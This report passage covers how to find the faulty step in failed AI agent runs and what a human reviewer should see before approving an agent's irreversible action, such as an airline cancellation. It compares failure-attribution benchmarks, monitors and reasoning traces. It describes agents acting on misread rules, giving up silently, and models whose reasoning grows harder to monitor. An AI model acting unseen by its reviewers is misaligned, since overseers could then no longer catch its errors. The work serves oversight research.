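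Finding mistakes proved much harder than finding sources. Liu and colleagues also tried their method on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of agents in which people marked the decisive error. The method found the exact step in 24% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 16% of the runs by hand-built teams, compared with 19% and 4% for random guessing. Asking GPT-4o to find the error did worse than the method, at no more than 17% and 9%. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also used Who&When, to test Shapley values combined with causal inference.

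*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) offers a likely reason. Later steps inherit an earlier mistake and can look worse than the step that caused it, so a method that scores each step separately tends to pick a consequence. In the airline run, the cancellation at step 6 looks far more alarming than the brief note at step 2. The paper's method uses the model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps each step depended on, then passes the evidence of error back to them. It found decisive errors more accurately than competing methods, without anyone labeling the faulty steps in advance.

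## What can a reviewer of an agent's actions be shown instead?

The airline's reviewer has to approve or reject step 6 before it takes effect, without already knowing whether the cancellation is wrong. The reviewer needs to see the few records that bear on the action side by side, with a warning if they conflict. Researchers have proposed a format for this, but most published methods are for working out what went wrong after a run has failed, when the person investigating already knows there was an error.

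### Before the action and after the failure

The difference matters because diagnosis starts with more information. In *CoLFA* (2026), a language-model judge receives a failed run and the correct answer to the task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested methods with and without the correct answer. For automatically generated teams of agents, a method that reads the log one step at a time found the faulty step 25.5% of the time when given the answer and 15.3% of the time without it. Even without the answer, the method did not have to determine whether something had gone wrong, because every run in the collection had failed.

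A reviewer can't assume that. If 2% of proposed cancellations are wrong, a method that always names a suspicious step will raise 49 false alarms for every real one. The reviewer also has less evidence before the action, since nobody has lost a ticket or complained yet. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, whereas a traditional program throws an error at the point of failure.

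*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one exception, a system called AgentForesight that looks for decisive errors while a run is still going.

### A packet for the cancellation

Chaduvula and colleagues propose a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of whether the explanation can be trusted. For a classifier, these might be SHAP scores, the input with the model's confidence, and a measure of how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace that links the agent's reasoning to its actions. The evidence includes the customer's request, the retrieved documents, and each tool's inputs and outputs. The signs of trustworthiness are flags for broken rules and checks on whether a re-run gives the same result.

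A packet for step 6 of the airline run could look like this:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Explanation | The agent proposes to cancel because the ticket is refundable and the customer has confirmed |
| Evidence: request | Cancel the flight if she can get her money back |
| Evidence: booking | Basic fare, $640 |
| Evidence: fare rule, as retrieved at step 2 | Flex fares are refundable; Basic fares are not |
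| Evidence: agent's note at step 2 | The ticket is refundable |
| Evidence: confirmation at step 5 | The customer agreed after the agent promised her $640 |
| Proposed tool call | Cancel the ticket (irreversible) |
| Warning | The agent's note conflicts with the rule for Basic fares |

The SHAP chart for this step made the note and the confirmation look like two good reasons to cancel. The packet also shows where each came from, so a reviewer can see that the rule contradicts the note and that the confirmation is a reply to the agent's own promise.

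The warning could come from a short program that compares the fare type in the booking with a list of refundable fares. It would catch this mistake every time, but only because someone had foreseen it. A second language model could compare any note with any retrieved text, but it might misread the text too. If it misreads this rule 30% of the time, independently of the agent, it will miss 30% of the agent's misreadings. If it is the same model as the agent and misreads the rule whenever the agent does, it will miss all of them. So the packet should include the rule itself whether or not there is a warning.

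The survey *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) shares several authors with the original proposal and gives a longer list of contents for the packet. The list includes alternatives the agent rejected, tool errors, timestamps, cryptographic signatures and energy use. The survey also sketches an automatic check before a decision goes out. The packet must have valid signatures and match the recorded trace, the agent's actions must agree with its plan, and any measured disparity between groups must stay below a limit. If a check fails, the system alerts a person and rolls the decision back.

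The wrongful cancellation could pass all of these checks, because the log is genuine, the agent followed its plan, and the mistake need not involve any disparity between groups. The checks would catch tampering or an agent that strayed from its plan, but catching a misread rule requires a separate check. The airline may also be unable to reverse a cancellation, so it would have to assemble the packet before the tool call.

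Attribution could still help to fill the packet. The airline run is short enough to show almost everything, but a long run may have hundreds of pages of history, and someone has to choose what the reviewer sees. Scores for step 6 would identify the note, and a link from the note would lead to the fare rule. However, fare rules that the agent never opened can't get a score, just as the scan missing from the nurse's referral couldn't. For irreversible actions, the airline would do better to set a list of records that must always appear and use attribution to add to it.

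### What the evidence can settle

Everything else in the packet is based on the logs, and their value depends on what they record. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, recording what each component read as well as what it wrote. A language model named the faulty step in 30% of runs when it could search the full logs, and in 17% when it had only the outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues also estimate that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' collection, which mostly records outputs. With an output-only log of the airline run, a reviewer would see the claim that the ticket was refundable but not the page behind it, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had misread the page or the page was wrong.

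The reviewer needs to see the relevant passage next to the claim. A link to a document shows where the claim came from, but the document may not support it. The agent's note would link correctly to the fare rules and still be false. Raza and colleagues suggest checking that the sources an agent cites match the documents it retrieved, but that check would not catch this error.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such a comparison can reveal. One agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and another compared two rankings at step 16. At step 19, the team of agents answered that the rankings shared five films, but the correct number was six. The table listed the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so the retrieval was correct and the mistake was in the comparison at step 16.

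Their method asks a language model to map how each step used earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps backwards and forwards. It found the exact faulty step in 52.7% of runs. When the researchers hid the links that traced how errors spread, but kept the same candidate steps and their contents, accuracy fell to 40.2%. This is fairly strong evidence that links between steps help a model diagnose failures. They might help people too, but the experiment didn't test that.

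Re-running an agent from a changed step can test a suspicion about that step rather than just support it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, letting the method re-run the system raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a modest gain for the extra work. Re-running can also show that no single step made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed airline and retail runs, looking for an action after which the agent could no longer reach the goal even if it made no further mistakes. They found one in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the agent had typically given up or handed the customer to a person while success was still possible. The share ranged from none of one model's failures on airline tasks to 87.4% of GPT-4.1's failures on telecom tasks.

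Some steps are practical to re-run even before approval. Reading the fare rules has no side effects, so the airline could have the agent read them five more times without seeing its earlier note. If the agent misreads them 30% of the time by chance, the probability that all five readings repeat the mistake is about 0.2%. Like redrawing a step, this catches only mistakes made by chance.

Labels from a second model are inexpensive but can be inaccurate. Naagarajan and Streif used a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters to judge whether each of 660 runs had failed, and it labelled 99% of them as failures. When they ranked the runs by the model's confidence, a random failed run ranked above a random successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that success depended on the final state of the airline's or shop's database, and a successful run could end with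 the same polite handover as a failed one. The Mistral model was small by the standards of late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

A detector based on the agent's internal activity did much better, ranking the pair correctly 79% of the time. But even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the firm accepts false alarms on 10% of the good runs. At its measured precision of 0.25, the detector would raise about 127 alerts, of which only 32 would be real failures, and would miss the other 18 failures. With 10 failures in 1,000 runs, only about one alert in seventeen would be real. Naagarajan and Streif sensibly conclude that such a monitor should be used to choose which runs people review first, not to replace their review.

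### How well can software find the faulty step?

Zhang and colleagues created Who&When, the standard test for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. They define the faulty step as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned failure into success, assuming the later steps adjust to the correction. Of three simple methods using GPT-4o, the best at naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best at naming the faulty step was right only 14.2% of the time.

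Methods from 2026 do much better. *FALAT* (2026) searches through the dependencies between steps, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) represents a run as a graph of influences. Jin and colleagues train a small network to recognise faulty steps from a language model's internal activity. The table compares some of the strongest results. Where a source reports results only for the two groups of runs separately, the last column gives their weighted average.

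| Method | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built team | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, one step at a time, without the answer | 15.3% | 8.8% | 13% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% | 41% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% | 42% |
| *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 55.2% | 29.3% | 47% |
| Deng and colleagues | not reported | not reported | 52.7% |

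The methods use different language models, so the ranking is only approximate. Much of the progress also comes from better models. Claude Opus 5 reached 42.4% on the automatically generated teams and 25.9% on the hand-built one just by reading the log one step at a time.

Finding the exact step where a long run went wrong remains hard. Deng and colleagues' method found it in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130 steps. Getting close is easier. On the hand-built team's runs, *FALAT* came within five steps of the error up to 53.4% of the time, which is useful to a reviewer who can read ten steps but not a hundred.

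Scores are far higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where researchers planted the errors. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on a sample of its text runs, and Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark. But a random guess at the step is right about 26% of the time on Pro, compared with about 6% on the hand-built team's runs in the original benchmark. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones. The results are encouraging but probably overstate how well the methods would do on an airline's own failures.

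A high score for finding the faulty step can mean very little if that step is usually in the same place. On one set of retail failures, Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step, without looking at the run, was right 96% of the time. In most of those runs the agent had given up, and the convention is to label the point where it gave up as the faulty step. None of the methods they tested came close to that score. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind.

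The benchmarks also differ on which step counts as the error. In the airline run, it is the misreading at step 2 under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because correcting it would have prevented the cancellation. Under Naagarajan and Streif's replay, it would be step 6, because the customer still had her ticket until then. Chen and colleagues blame a later step if it was responsible for catching the error, so the result depends on whether the agent was supposed to recheck the fare.

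A diagnosis that is often wrong can still help developers, because they can test a fix before adopting it. Deng and colleagues fed their diagnoses into a system that rewrites an agent's instructions for spreadsheet tasks. The agents' accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the system relied on its own analysis of failures. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a single cancellation cannot test the decision first.

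### The agent's written reasoning

The packet should include the agent's written reasoning, because the agent's note is the clearest evidence of what went wrong at step 2. Without the note, the reviewer would see a Basic ticket, a rule against refunds and a proposed cancellation, but would have to guess why the agent thought these were compatible.

As with the nurse's model, though, the agent's stated reasons may not be the real ones. Chaduvula and colleagues call reasoning traces "necessary but insufficient" and recommend checking each stated intention against the action, the tool's output and the resulting change in the agent's state, and flagging any mismatch. For example, if the agent writes that it has rechecked the fare, the log should contain a second look at the booking.

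The reasoning may also be missing. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A packet should therefore be useful to the reviewer even if the agent writes no reasoning. The booking, the retrieved rule and the proposed call come from the tools' records, and they are enough to show that this customer would not get her money back.

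### Would people catch the mistake?

There is little evidence that a packet helps people approve or reject actions. Chaduvula and colleagues used its parts to organize their analysis and did not test it on reviewers. Raza and colleagues say their survey includes no controlled user studies. The benchmarks score software on runs that have already failed, so they can't show how often a person would stop a bad action or block a good one.

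Labelling those benchmarks gives some idea of how hard it is for people to review raw logs. Zhang and colleagues' three experts spent about 84 hours on 184 runs, or 27 minutes per run, and were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels, even though they knew that every run had failed. At that pace, fifty approvals would take almost 23 hours. Approving one action should be quicker than finding one mistake among dozens of steps, but few firms could afford to have someone read the whole log each time.

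A packet saves time by leaving things out, which is also a risk. In the fact-checking experiment with 208 people, those who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the source documents. That is a reason to print the fare rule on the approval screen and not just link to it. Reviewers could also come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to approve, which would be another form of automation bias.

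An airline could test this with simulated bookings. It would give reviewers a queue of mostly correct cancellations with a few wrong ones, and leave the warning off some of the wrong ones. Some reviewers would see the ordinary log, some the packet without warnings, and some the full packet. The airline would then count how many wrong cancellations each group approved, how many correct ones it rejected, and how long it took.
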